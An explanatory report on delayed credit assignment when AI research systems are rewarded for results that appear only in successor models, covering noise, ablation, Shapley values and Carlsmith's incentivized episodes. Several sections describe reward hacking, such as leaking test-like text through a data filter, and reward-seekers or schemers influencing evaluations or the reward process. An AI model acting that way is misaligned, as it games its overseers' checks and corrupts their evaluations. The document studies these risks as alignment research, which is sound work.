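# Delayed credit assignment in AI research: rewarding a system for results that appear only in later models

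## What is the problem with rewarding research whose value shows only in a later model?

Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It is an old problem in machine learning, but in AI research the delay between action and result is unusually long. AI companies now use AI systems for part of the research behind their next models, including writing training code, running experiments, cleaning data and proposing changes to how a model learns. A company can also train such a system to do this work better by rewarding it when the work turns out well. But much AI research can be judged only after someone has trained a new model with it and put that model into use, which takes months.

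In this report, a research system is an AI model, together with its tools, that does AI research and development and may itself be trained on how well that work turns out. A successor is a later model whose training used something the research system contributed. A late outcome is a result that appears only once a successor exists or is in use.

### One data filter, from January to September

Suppose that in January a research system proposes a new filter for a laboratory's training data, which scores web pages and discards the poor ones. The same day, it trains two tiny models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and the first does better. In March the laboratory uses the filter in a large training run, along with many other changes. The run produces a successor model, which the laboratory evaluates in June and deploys in July. In September users find that the model misreads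 questions in informal or broken English, perhaps because the filter discarded pages written that way.

The laboratory could hand out a reward at any of these points.

| Date | What the laboratory could reward | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| January, on proposal | A judge's opinion of the idea | Whether the filter does anything useful |
| January, after the small test | The gap between the two tiny models | Whether the gain survives in a large model, next to other changes |
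| March | The decision to adopt the filter | Whether the finished model will be better; adoption shows only that people believed in the filter |
| June | The successor's test scores | How much of any gain is due to the filter, and how the model behaves with real users |
| July | Use, complaints, sales | Rare failures and slow ones |
| September | A penalty for the flaw | Whether the filter caused it, and what else will turn up |

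The January test takes so few resources that it can be repeated hundreds of times, and little besides the filter could have produced the gap. June's scores are much closer to what the laboratory cares about, but there is only one set of them, and a great many people and programs contributed to it. There is also no date when the assessment becomes final, since results after September, where the example ends, could still change it.

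### How a reward changes a system

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, and the training algorithm receives numbers, called *rewards*, for how they went. It then makes whatever went well more likely next time. The system's *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is stored in the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the output, and an action may be a word, a command or a whole proposal. An *episode* is the period over which the algorithm adds up rewards before starting a new count, such as a game of chess. For a research system, the designers might choose one research session.

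The sum of rewards is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count. Suppose the filter earns +1 for the January test, +2 for the June evaluation, and −5 for the September flaw. With γ at 1, all three rewards count in full. The total is then +1 if the sum stops in January, +3 if it stops in June, and −2 if it stops in September, so the same proposal is encouraged or discouraged depending on when the sum stops.

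The designers still face that choice if they discount later rewards. If each day counts as a step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, June's reward keeps about 22% of its value after 150 days, and September's penalty keeps about 9% after 240. The two discounted amounts almost cancel, leaving a total close to +1, about what the January test would have given alone. Designers of language-model training commonly leave γ at 1 and count actions as steps instead of days, so a late reward counts in full if it is given.

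The algorithm then has to turn the return into a change in the weights. A *policy-gradient update* does it like this:

θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The baseline b is usually the average return of comparable attempts, and α sets the step size. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

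In its simplest form, the algorithm applies this to every action in the episode with the same G. The idea for the filter, the choice of test, a corrected typo and a pointless directory listing all get the same credit. This does little harm over many thousands of episodes, because pointless listings turn up about as often in bad sessions as in good ones and the accidents average out, but they can't average out when there is only one successor.

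The formula does not depend on when G is measured, so a laboratory could store a record of the January session and fill in G in June. By then it has probably retrained the research system, perhaps more than once, but the update assumes that the actions came from the current policy. The usual correction multiplies the update by the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the January policy. When the two policies differ greatly, these ratios become extreme and the update is mostly noise. If G includes June's scores, the training also depends on results in June, even if the laboratory calls only the January session an episode. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the longer span, from January to June, the incentivized episode.

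The example has two loops. In the *inner loop*, which starts in March, an algorithm trains the successor by repeatedly adjusting its weights on the filtered text. The *outer loop* uses the result of a whole inner loop to change, or choose between, the things that produced it, in this case the research system's policy. Reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of episodes, but a laboratory that trains three large models a year would get only three results a year for its outer loop.

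### Where the name comes from

The term "credit assignment" goes back to Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an early survey of the field. A chess program gets a clear result at the end of a game, after making a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked, "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" One answer is to split the credit equally among them. Minsky wrote that this works when the decisions are independent enough of one another, but that the machines it worked for were weak problem-solvers.

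Minsky's cautionary example was a machine by a researcher named Friedberg that was supposed to learn to write programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, and whenever one worked, it favoured each of that program's instructions, in the same position, in later attempts. It took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because the machine rewarded instructions one by one when they were useful only as part of a group. A data filter may well pose the same problem if it helps only with a particular mix of text or way of training.

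The remedies Minsky favoured all provide a training signal before the task ends. He agreed with Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, that a bare win or loss carries too little information to learn from in any reasonable time, and that a learning program should break the task into subgoals and reward those. He admired Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which compared its quick rating of a position with the rating it reached by looking several moves ahead. It used the difference as its training signal, so it could learn at every move without finishing a game. Minsky also sketched a machine that would learn which signals tend to come before a reward and then treat those signals as rewards themselves. He warned that "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition," a concern that still applies to early stand-ins for late results.

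Samuel's program could at least play another game under the same rules. Nobody can rerun March so cheaply.

In early programs designed to improve themselves, a person often did the credit assignment. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

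### How much AI research AI systems now do

Lenat had one program to watch, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Anthropic published the figures that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, but ran no part of the measured work entirely on its own. The share Claude led was 1% in March, according to KSL, and under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

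The 26% calls for caution because Anthropic's models graded the work of Anthropic's models. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). The figure also measures a share of the work, not a share of the ideas that made the next model better, and those ideas are what would need to be credited for a late reward.

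METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated how much faster the company's models are improving. Its central estimate, as reported by Ben Lorica in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with AI assistance responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did not find that AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in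 October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

When a laboratory develops models faster, the next model shows sooner how well January's filter worked. But the laboratory also replaces the research system sooner, so the policy may still have changed by the time the result arrives.

No laboratory is publicly known to train a research system on how its successors turn out, and laboratories have disclosed very little about how they reward research work. The three measurements in Anthropic's post cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes, but not rewards. The public record does show fast progress on research tasks that a grader can score immediately. One example is CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's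 *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating that test fifteen months later. A data filter for a future model can't be scored immediately, because its value depends on how it affects a model that does not exist yet.

Even people who want laboratories to train models on research are vague about how to do it. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, the blogger shash42 argues that such training would build abilities today's models lack, but concedes that rewards for the impact of research "only arrive after a long time, and are noisy". shash42 thinks rewarding outcomes will not be enough, and admits to "little clarity on what the training loop even looks like". Researchers have built small versions of training that rewards a model for results in its successors, but nobody is known to have adopted it at full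 scale, so for now it is a proposal to examine.

### Whether it can work, and what it would teach

A laboratory that wanted to reward such research would first have to find out whether anyone can assign the credit. Thousands of sessions and many people shaped the model behind June's scores, and the laboratory did not train an otherwise identical model without the filter for comparison.

Such a reward can also encourage cheating. A research system rewarded for June's scores can increase its reward by designing better filters, but also by letting through text that closely resembles the June test questions. The latter is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not want, and it works here only because the reward depends on June's scores. Better credit assignment would make this worry more pressing. A reward too noisy to distinguish good filters from bad ones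 teaches a system little, whereas one that reliably follows June's scores reinforces whatever the system did in January to raise them, including letting through text that resembles the test.

People who discuss that worry often fail to distinguish between what training directly rewards, what a training algorithm rewards by accident, and what goals a trained model may form anyway. A laboratory that leaves June's scores out of the reward changes what training directly rewards. It needs separate evidence to tell whether the algorithm could still favour January actions that raise those scores, and whether the model could form the goal of raising them for some other reason.

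## How can anyone tell which contribution made the next model better?

In June the laboratory has one successor model, a handful of test scores and perhaps hundreds of changes that might explain them. The filter's share of the credit is hard to estimate, partly because training the same model twice gives different scores and partly because the other changes can raise or lower the filter's effect. More training runs would help with both problems, but a laboratory trains only a few large models a year.

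### How much scores vary by chance

A model starts training with random weights and reads its text in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so changing the seed gives a somewhat different model. To measure this variation, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models of a billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the text in the other ten. Scores also vary within a single training run. Among the last 30 saved versions of billion-weight models, scores on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points.

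Such noise can be larger than the effect under study. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs, because repeating them all would cost too much. In a check with three seeds, the baseline's score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, and the apparent effect of the new training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

Averages over many tests vary less between training runs than single test scores do. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three runs of one model differed by at most 0.2 points in their average over ten tests, but by more than a point on individual tests. Those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so full repeats would probably differ more. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 complete runs of smaller models and found that most behaved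 alike but some were outliers. A laboratory that trains its next model only once can't tell whether that run was an outlier.

### What it would cost to test 200 changes

Suppose the successor contains 200 changes, each worth 0.1 points on an overall score, and the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the gains simply add up, the changes are worth 20 points together, and one run with all of them and one without would be enough to show that they work. Measuring the filter's effect is much harder, because a gain of 0.1 points is small compared with the chance variation.

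The direct way is to train pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, and average the differences. Each difference contains the noise of two runs, so its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. After n pairs, the standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is:

0.71 / √n

Reducing that to 0.05, half the size of the effect, takes about 200 pairs, or 400 runs. Doing the same for all 200 changes takes 80,000 runs. Comparing every change against one shared pool of baseline runs would cut the total to about 23,000.

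It is cheaper to make each run count for every change. The laboratory flips a coin for each change in each run, so that about half of the runs include the filter, and compares the average score of those runs with the average of the rest. The other 199 changes now add noise of their own. A change worth 0.1 points that appears in half of the runs adds a variance of 0.1² / 4 = 0.0025, so 199 of them add 0.4975. Run-to-run noise adds 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.7475. Over N runs, the standard error is:

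√(4 × 0.7475 / N)

This reaches 0.05 at about 1,200 runs, and the same runs can be used for all 200 changes. A regression that estimates all the effects together removes most of the noise from the other changes and needs about 600 runs. Even without chance variation, the laboratory needs 201 runs to estimate 200 unknown effects and the starting level, unless it assumes that most of the changes do nothing.

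At three large models a year, 1,200 runs would take 400 years and 80,000 runs would take nearly 27,000 years. Small models make such experiments feasible, but the gains may not carry over to large ones. Even with a standard error of 0.05, about half of these 200 real improvements would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Credit is hardest to assign when every gain is small and equal, but real gains are often uneven. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) traces a 27-point gain on an image-recognition test to the changes an AI research agent made, and the first accepted change accounted for about four-fifths of it. With the noise assumed here, a 2-point gain would be nearly three standard errors from zero after a single pair of runs. A laboratory could therefore credit a few big ideas with some confidence but could not distinguish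 the many small ones from noise.

A single run can also be enough when each change has its own measure of success. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once inside one training run, with models of up to 2.7 billion weights. One experiment inserted facts about made-up people and things, and another hid watermarks in the text. They tested for each effect separately, so they didn't have to divide a shared score among the experiments. The experiments altered only 1.8% of the training text, and a separate test found negligible interactions between them. Similarly, testing the model on questions in broken English could reveal September's flaw in the data filter. But someone would have to think of that test beforehand, and other changes to the data could still affect its result.

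### When changes do not add up

The calculation for 200 changes assumes that each change is worth the same regardless of what else is in the model. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested that assumption on five published improvements to small language models. Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds.

Most of the gains did combine, but the results conflicted for one of the five, a small gate added to the part of the network that relates words to each other. Adding the gate alone to the basic model lowered the prediction error by 0.019 nats (the unit of that error). Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the error by 0.0018 nats, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Work on the gate would therefore earn a reward under the first comparison but not under the second.

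Testing half of the combinations also left some effects impossible to separate. For example, the joint effect of the gate and a new optimiser looked exactly like the joint effect of the other three changes, and repeating the runs could not distinguish them. With 200 changes, 19,900 pairs might interact, and so might larger groups.

Interactions between improvements can be large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power each of several historical improvements saves. Multiplying the separate savings gave a prediction that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less computing power than an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. If a laboratory rewarded each improvement for its separate saving, it would credit the improvements with far more progress than they produced together.

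### Taking one change away

Researchers call it an *ablation* when they remove one component and measure what the system loses. Applied to an actor's reward, the same subtraction gives a *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G(everything) − G(everything, with a default in place of i)

G is the overall result and i is the action in question. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that the subtraction removes some of the noise from other actors. In a simulator, it can also remove the effect of chance, because the second run can repeat the same random events.

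In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator in which eight crews and aircraft fight a spreading fire. The program replays each step without one agent's water or fireline, then rewards that agent for the burning its work prevented. Agents trained this way reached a burn score of 20.9% (lower is better), compared with 26.6% for agents that all received the team's reward.

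A laboratory can't replay a training run that exactly. Even with the same seed, a different filter produces different training text, so the two runs soon diverge. The estimated difference reward for the filter then has a standard deviation of 0.71 points around a true value of 0.1, and each estimate requires another full-scale run. The laboratory also has to choose a default to compare the filter with, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this choice can be problematic. The filter may look excellent compared with no filter but useless compared with last year's. The laboratory could instead compare the filter's result with the average result of the filters the policy might have chosen, but it would then have to train on several of those too.

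A network trained to predict the overall result can stand in for the missing run, but its estimates of credit can be badly wrong. Moghaddasi also tested four such networks. They predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9 (1 would be perfect), but their estimates of the credit due to single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. One action makes a small difference to a large fire, so a network can predict the fire accurately and still get that difference badly wrong. A forecast of a successor's scores could fail in the same way, since the amount of computing power alone probably explains much of the score. Measuring the credit directly was also hard. For the one network Moghaddasi checked this far, 256 replays of each action were still too few to rank an agent's 20 possible actions.

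### Sharing credit among combinations

Removing one change at a time goes wrong when changes interact. If two filters discard the same spam, removing either makes no difference, and both earn nothing. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, instead averages what a change adds over every order in which the changes could have arrived:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other changes, |S| is the size of that set, n is the total number of changes, and v is the score of a model trained with a given set of changes.

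Suppose a filter adds 1 point on its own, a new mix of text sources also adds 1, and a new optimiser adds 2. The filter and the mix add an extra 3 points when used together, so the full model gains 7. The three changes can be added in six possible orders. The filter adds 1 point in the three orders where it comes before the mix and 4 points in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5.

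| Change | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full model | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Text mix | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Optimiser | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 7 points that the model gained. Ablation counts the extra 3 points twice, and testing each change alone misses them. But calculating Shapley values requires the score of a model for every combination of changes, which means eight models for three changes and about 1.6 × 10^60 for 200. Sampling some of the orders in which the changes could be added gives an estimate, but each new combination still requires training another model.

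*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids this problem for training data. At each update, the method compares the direction a piece of text pushes the weights with the direction that would improve the model on a validation example. The text gets credit when the two directions agree, and the method adds up the credit over the run. In a pilot with GPT-2, an early language model, about 16% of a curated text collection had negative value, and removing it made training faster.

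The method depends on each piece of text contributing its own update to the weights. A new architecture or learning-rate schedule contributes no such update, and neither does text that a filter discarded before training. The laboratory would have to run the discarded text through the model too to learn what was lost by filtering it out. Even then, the method would assign credit only for performance on the validation examples, and September's users might ask about something else.

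### Learning from many finished attempts

Other methods need no second version of the same run. They look for patterns across many attempts whose results are already in. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict the final return from the part of an attempt it has seen so far. Each step then earns the change in that prediction:

r′ₜ = ĝ(steps 1 to t) − ĝ(steps 1 to t − 1)

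Here ĝ is the predicted return. If the forecast for June rises from 2.0 to 2.6 points when the research system proposes the filter, the proposal receives a reward of 0.6 in January. A pointless directory listing that doesn't change the forecast receives nothing. A correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the true return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, because of this, even a poor division of the return leaves the best policy unchanged, though a good one speeds up learning. Across 52 Atari video games, RUDDER learned faster on average than a standard method in 32 and slower in 20, with the clearest gains in games whose rewards come late.

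An Atari game ends in minutes and can restart at once, so the predictor has many finished attempts to learn from. The laboratory would produce only three finished attempts a year, each from a different research system working with different colleagues. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that the network has problems with very long sequences and may create spurious rewards. In the Atari experiments, they split the games into pieces of 500 frames.

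*Hindsight credit assignment* starts from the result and works backwards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the return is known:

credit = [ 1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G) ] · G

Here π is again the policy, and h is the probability that the action was a, given that the return was G. Suppose the research system proposes this kind of filter in 10% of comparable sessions, but in 20% of those with a certain high return. The bracket is then 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the proposal is credited with half of that return. If the filter were equally common in the high-return sessions, it would get no credit.

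The 20% has to be estimated from data, and one successor supplies only one value of G. Noise makes the estimate harder. In one of the toy problems, irrelevant random rewards arrived between the decision and its effect, and this version did only about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise. A variant that uses the later situation instead of the return did better. For the filter, the later situation might be that the training text contains little informal English, which the laboratory could check in March. The laboratory would still need many comparable cases to learn how often the filter leads to that situation and what score follows.

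### Credit within a long session

Since 2025, much of the work on credit assignment has concerned language models that act over many steps. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on the subject, most of them about splitting one final reward among the tokens, steps or tool calls that led to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the hindsight idea to such models. Estimating h is difficult in practice, as *GraphHCA* (2026) notes. The earlier method does it by giving the language model the outcome and running it again, which replaces a frequency observed over many attempts with the model's own estimate.

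*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead mixes credit shared equally across the whole attempt, which is crude, with credit based on comparing individual steps, which is noisy. The mix at each step depends on how improbable the model's output was. This gave the best average success rates among the methods compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Other researchers have a language model score each step, using its judgment in place of a measured result.

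According to Zhang, researchers have tested these methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, whereas coding agents often take 50 to 100 and research agents may run for days. Zhang also shows that a comparison measures cause only if the researcher restores the exact situation before an action, continues once with that action and once with an alternative, and keeps the rules the same afterwards. Without that, a researcher may not be able to tell from a written log even whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's proof, a hidden coin decides the action and the reward always comes out the same, so the log is identical whether the action helps or harms on average. The January log would also be missing much that mattered to the filter, such as what other teams were changing that month.

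Most of this work divides credit for a result produced by one attempt, or by one team working on one task. When the result is a successor model's improvement, the laboratory must first work out how much of it came from the January session. A method that divides June's whole gain among the steps of that session credits the session with everyone else's work.

### What a shared score pays for

A laboratory that can't separate the contributions could give the same reward to every session that led to the next model. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this approach, which credits an action with whatever follows it, as unbiased but typically high in variance. The credit is right on average over enough attempts, but it can be far off in any one of them.

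Giving every session the successor's full score change can be badly wrong in any one release. Suppose that the successor scores 3 points above the baseline, and that one session's filter added 0.1 of that while another session added nothing. Both receive +3, so the second is a free rider. Now suppose that another team's bug lowers the successor to 4 points below the baseline. It would have been 4.1 below without the filter, but the filter's session still receives −4, and the update makes the system less likely to produce good filters.

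Changing the baseline doesn't show which sessions improved the successor. If all the sessions behind one successor share its score and the baseline is their average, every session's score equals the baseline and the update is zero. The laboratory has to compare sessions behind different successors, but those successors also differ in their data, computing power and the people who worked on them.

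Free riding already occurs in teams of language models when one agent does almost nothing but receives equal credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among the recurring failures of shared rewards. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces this behavior to how a common training method calculates its updates, and reduces it by using a measure, inspired by the Shapley value, of each agent's influence.

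A team of agents can still learn from a shared reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 tests outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. But each step used a large batch of attempts, so chance effects in individual attempts could average out.

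The calculation for 200 changes gives a rough idea of how many successors that averaging would need. A shared score compares releases that contain the filter with releases that don't, while everything else varies, so even if the laboratory switched changes on and off at random, it would need about 1,200 successors to detect the filter's contribution of 0.1 points. After three, it would mostly be reinforcing whatever its research system happened to be doing in the months before a good release.

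## Does a late reward directly select for goals beyond the research session?

If a laboratory rewards its research system for June's scores despite the noise, training favours January work that improves the June successor, which does not exist until months after the research session ends. Whether this selects for a goal beyond the episode depends on what "episode" means, and AI researchers use the word in two ways.

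### Two meanings of "episode"

Joe Carlsmith separates the two meanings in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such systems, which he calls schemers, have goals that extend past the end of the episode, so he has to define where an episode ends.

The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming stretch of activity that designers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. For a chatbot it might be one conversation, and here it is the research session.

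The *incentivized episode* is the period, starting when the model acts, over which training directly pressures the model to take consequences into account. Its length depends on how the training works, regardless of what the designers call an episode. Carlsmith includes later events if they happened partly because of the model's action and can change an update to the weights. A model that ignores these events loses reward, and the updates push it to take them into account. Events outside the period cannot affect any update.

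Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that starts on January 1, 2023 and finishes on July 1. The incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because no update could have depended on anything that happened after July 1. An action taken on June 1 has at most one month of consequences that could still affect the weights. If every reward in the run depended only on the ten minutes after an action, the incentivized episode could be as short as ten minutes.

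Basing the reward on a forecast does not lengthen what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. If a judge in January predicts June's score and the laboratory rewards the system based on that prediction, Carlsmith does not count June as part of the episode, because June has not happened yet.

The two kinds of episode often match. Designers tend to give the reward when the intuitive episode ends, the environment usually resets at that point, as a chessboard does after each game, and one episode has no obvious way of affecting the next. AI research differs on all three counts if the reward isn't given until June. The filter from January stays in the laboratory's code and determines what text is available to later sessions.

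### From June's score to January's behaviour

A late reward lengthens the incentivized episode. Suppose, for example, that the research system can propose a strict filter or a lenient one, and at first it proposes each half the time. The strict filter gains 2 points in January's small test but only 1 in the June successor. The lenient filter gains 1 point in January and 3 in June.

If the laboratory rewards the January test, the average return is 1.5. The strict filter scores half a point above that baseline and the lenient one half a point below, so the updates make the strict filter more likely. If the laboratory rewards June's score instead, the average is 2. The strict filter scores a point below and the lenient one a point above, so the updates make the lenient filter more likely. The sessions and the training algorithm are the same in both cases, and only the date of the measurement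 differs.

A system that always picked the filter with the better small-test score would keep choosing the strict one, and the updates in June would keep penalizing that choice. A system that worked out which filter would help the successor more would earn more reward. The training therefore directly punishes the research system for ignoring the June results, and the incentivized episode runs from January to June even if the designers call one day's session an episode.

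So a late reward directly selects for goals beyond the intuitive episode, but not for goals beyond the incentivized episode. Wanting a good June successor is not a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense, because training rewards the system partly for June's score.

The update formula contains actions and returns but no term for goals. A research system could learn to propose lenient filters out of habit, without knowing that June or a successor exists. That habit would earn high rewards as long as lenient filters worked better, and would fail on the first project where a strict filter was better. If the research is varied, a system that aims to produce a good successor would probably earn more than one with any fixed habit, but the reward alone doesn't establish which of the two the system has learned.

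Nothing after the last reward date has this kind of influence. If the laboratory takes its last measurement in June, two filters that score equally well then get the same update, even if one will harm users in September. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that no training process on Earth can directly punish a model for failing to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Training does punish a model for giving up reward within the incentivized episode in return for something later. A research system would lose reward if it weakened the June successor to serve some plan for 2030, but not if it prepared for 2030 without lowering the June score.

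The pressure may still be weak. In the earlier calculation, the filter's gain was 0.1 points against chance variation of 0.5, so June's update would favour the filter only about 58% of the time. Even that figure assumes the chance variation follows a bell curve and the laboratory knows exactly what the successor would have scored on average without the filter.

### What a longer incentivized episode puts within reach

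A reader's comment under another copy of Carlsmith's text describes a practical way to find the extent of an episode, which is to list everything on a causal path from the model's action to its reward. The episode is roughly the region of time and space that contains everything on the list. For a reward at the end of a January session, the list includes only the filter, the two tiny models and the program that tests them. For a reward in June, it also includes the March training run, the successor, the June test questions, the program that scores the answers, and the staff who decide which scores to record.

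A reward-seeker, meaning a model that aims at reward itself rather than the task, has a reason to influence anything on that list. If the reward comes in June, it could gain by acting in January to change how the laboratory tests its models in May. Carlsmith discusses a similar case with month-long episodes. A model that wants reward on the episode would have an incentive to support attempts to seize control of the reward process, as long as they paid off within the month. Such a model is not a schemer, but Carlsmith writes that it looks more like one as the episode gets longer.

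A June reward directly selects for work aimed at the June score, even though it does not directly select for goals about 2030. Five months is long enough for a capable system to do a good deal of harm for the sake of that score, so the argument so far gives a laboratory only limited reassurance.

### Is the concept confused?

A commenter on Carlsmith's section argues at length that the idea of an incentivized episode is confused. The commenter mainly objects to the claim that, by definition, training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything after the episode. In the commenter's view, a definition can establish which events cause the updates but not what those updates encourage, so "incentivizing episode" would be a better name.

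The comment supports this with a thought experiment. Designers with superb tools for reading a model's internal workings pick a date and reward any internal pattern that amounts to caring about what happens after it. Events after that date don't affect the updates, yet the training pushes the model towards caring about them as directly as any training could. The comment also draws a comparison with arithmetic, where keeping x small is the same as keeping x² small, so it makes no difference which of the two someone controls. Similarly, if good performance within an episode reliably went together with some longer-term goal, rewarding the performance would also select for the goal.

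The objection succeeds against some of Carlsmith's wording. Carlsmith describes a company that wants a model to care about long-term profit and therefore rewards it, in the short term, for actions that look likely to produce that profit. If the company judges well enough, a model that really does pursue long-term profit might earn the most reward. Carlsmith concedes that this training could fairly be described as pushing the model directly towards the longer-term goal, which is hard to reconcile with a definition on which training never directly does so. Carlsmith admits that the definition gets tricky here and invites others to make it more precise.

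The boundary based on cause and effect still holds, however. The laboratory can examine its training program to check whether September's complaints enter the calculation of an update. Even if they don't, the laboratory can't infer that the research system is indifferent to what happens in September. If the people who score the successor in June give higher marks to work that seems likely to serve users well for years, they might train the system to care about September without any data from that month.

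The comment goes on to treat the whole of training as the episode, on the grounds that only this limit is true by definition. That seems too broad to be useful here, because it hides the difference between two kinds of six-month run. A run that rewards every session on the same day favours the strict filter, while one that delays the reward until June favours the lenient one. The better lesson from the objection is that designers have to investigate how long the incentivized episode is, as Carlsmith also recommends. They can get this wrong. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) found that some training methods reward behaviour across episodes even though they appear to score each episode separately.

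### Updating the January system in June

The argument about the two filters assumed that June's score changes the weights of the system that did the work in January. But the laboratory may well have retrained or replaced that system by June. June's result can still have an effect in at least four ways, which differ in which system's weights change and which consequences the change depends on.

The most literal method is to keep the old weights. In January the laboratory saves a copy of the research system's weights with a full log of the session, and in June it applies the update to that copy. Those exact weights produced the actions in the log, so the laboratory does not need the correction for a changed policy. The update changes the same system that did the work, and it depends on everything that happened from January to June.

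The result is a slightly better version of a model that is five months out of date. The laboratory could return to the January copy and discard all the training since. It could stop training the research system while it waits, which would allow only about two updates a year. Or it could calculate the change from the January copy and add it to the current weights, hoping it still helps after months of other training.

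Carlsmith considers a company that wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year. The company could let the model act, wait a year, and reward it according to the profit, but Carlsmith concludes that this isn't a good strategy because there isn't enough time to repeat it. A laboratory that stores old weights until June before rewarding them faces the same problem, with a slightly shorter wait.

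### Rewarding now and editing later

A laboratory does not have to choose between a fast reward and a late one. It can give a provisional reward in January and correct it whenever news arrives. In the original example of the data filter, the filter's total was +1 after the January test, +3 after the June evaluation and −2 after September's flaw. Write g for ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the proposal more likely. The three updates are then:

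- January: α · (1 − b) · g
- June: α · (3 − 1) · g
- September: α · (−2 − 3) · g

The updates add up to α · (−2 − b) · g, which is the update the laboratory would have made if it had waited until September and had all the results. The sum is exact only if g stays the same. In practice g changes whenever the weights do, so after months of other training the corrections only roughly cancel the earlier updates.

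Here the laboratory updates the weights of the current research system, which developed from the January one. Each update depends on consequences up to the date of that update. If the laboratory never stops rewarding earlier work for its later results, the incentivized episode has no end date fixed in advance. It ends for a given system when the laboratory last updates that system's weights.

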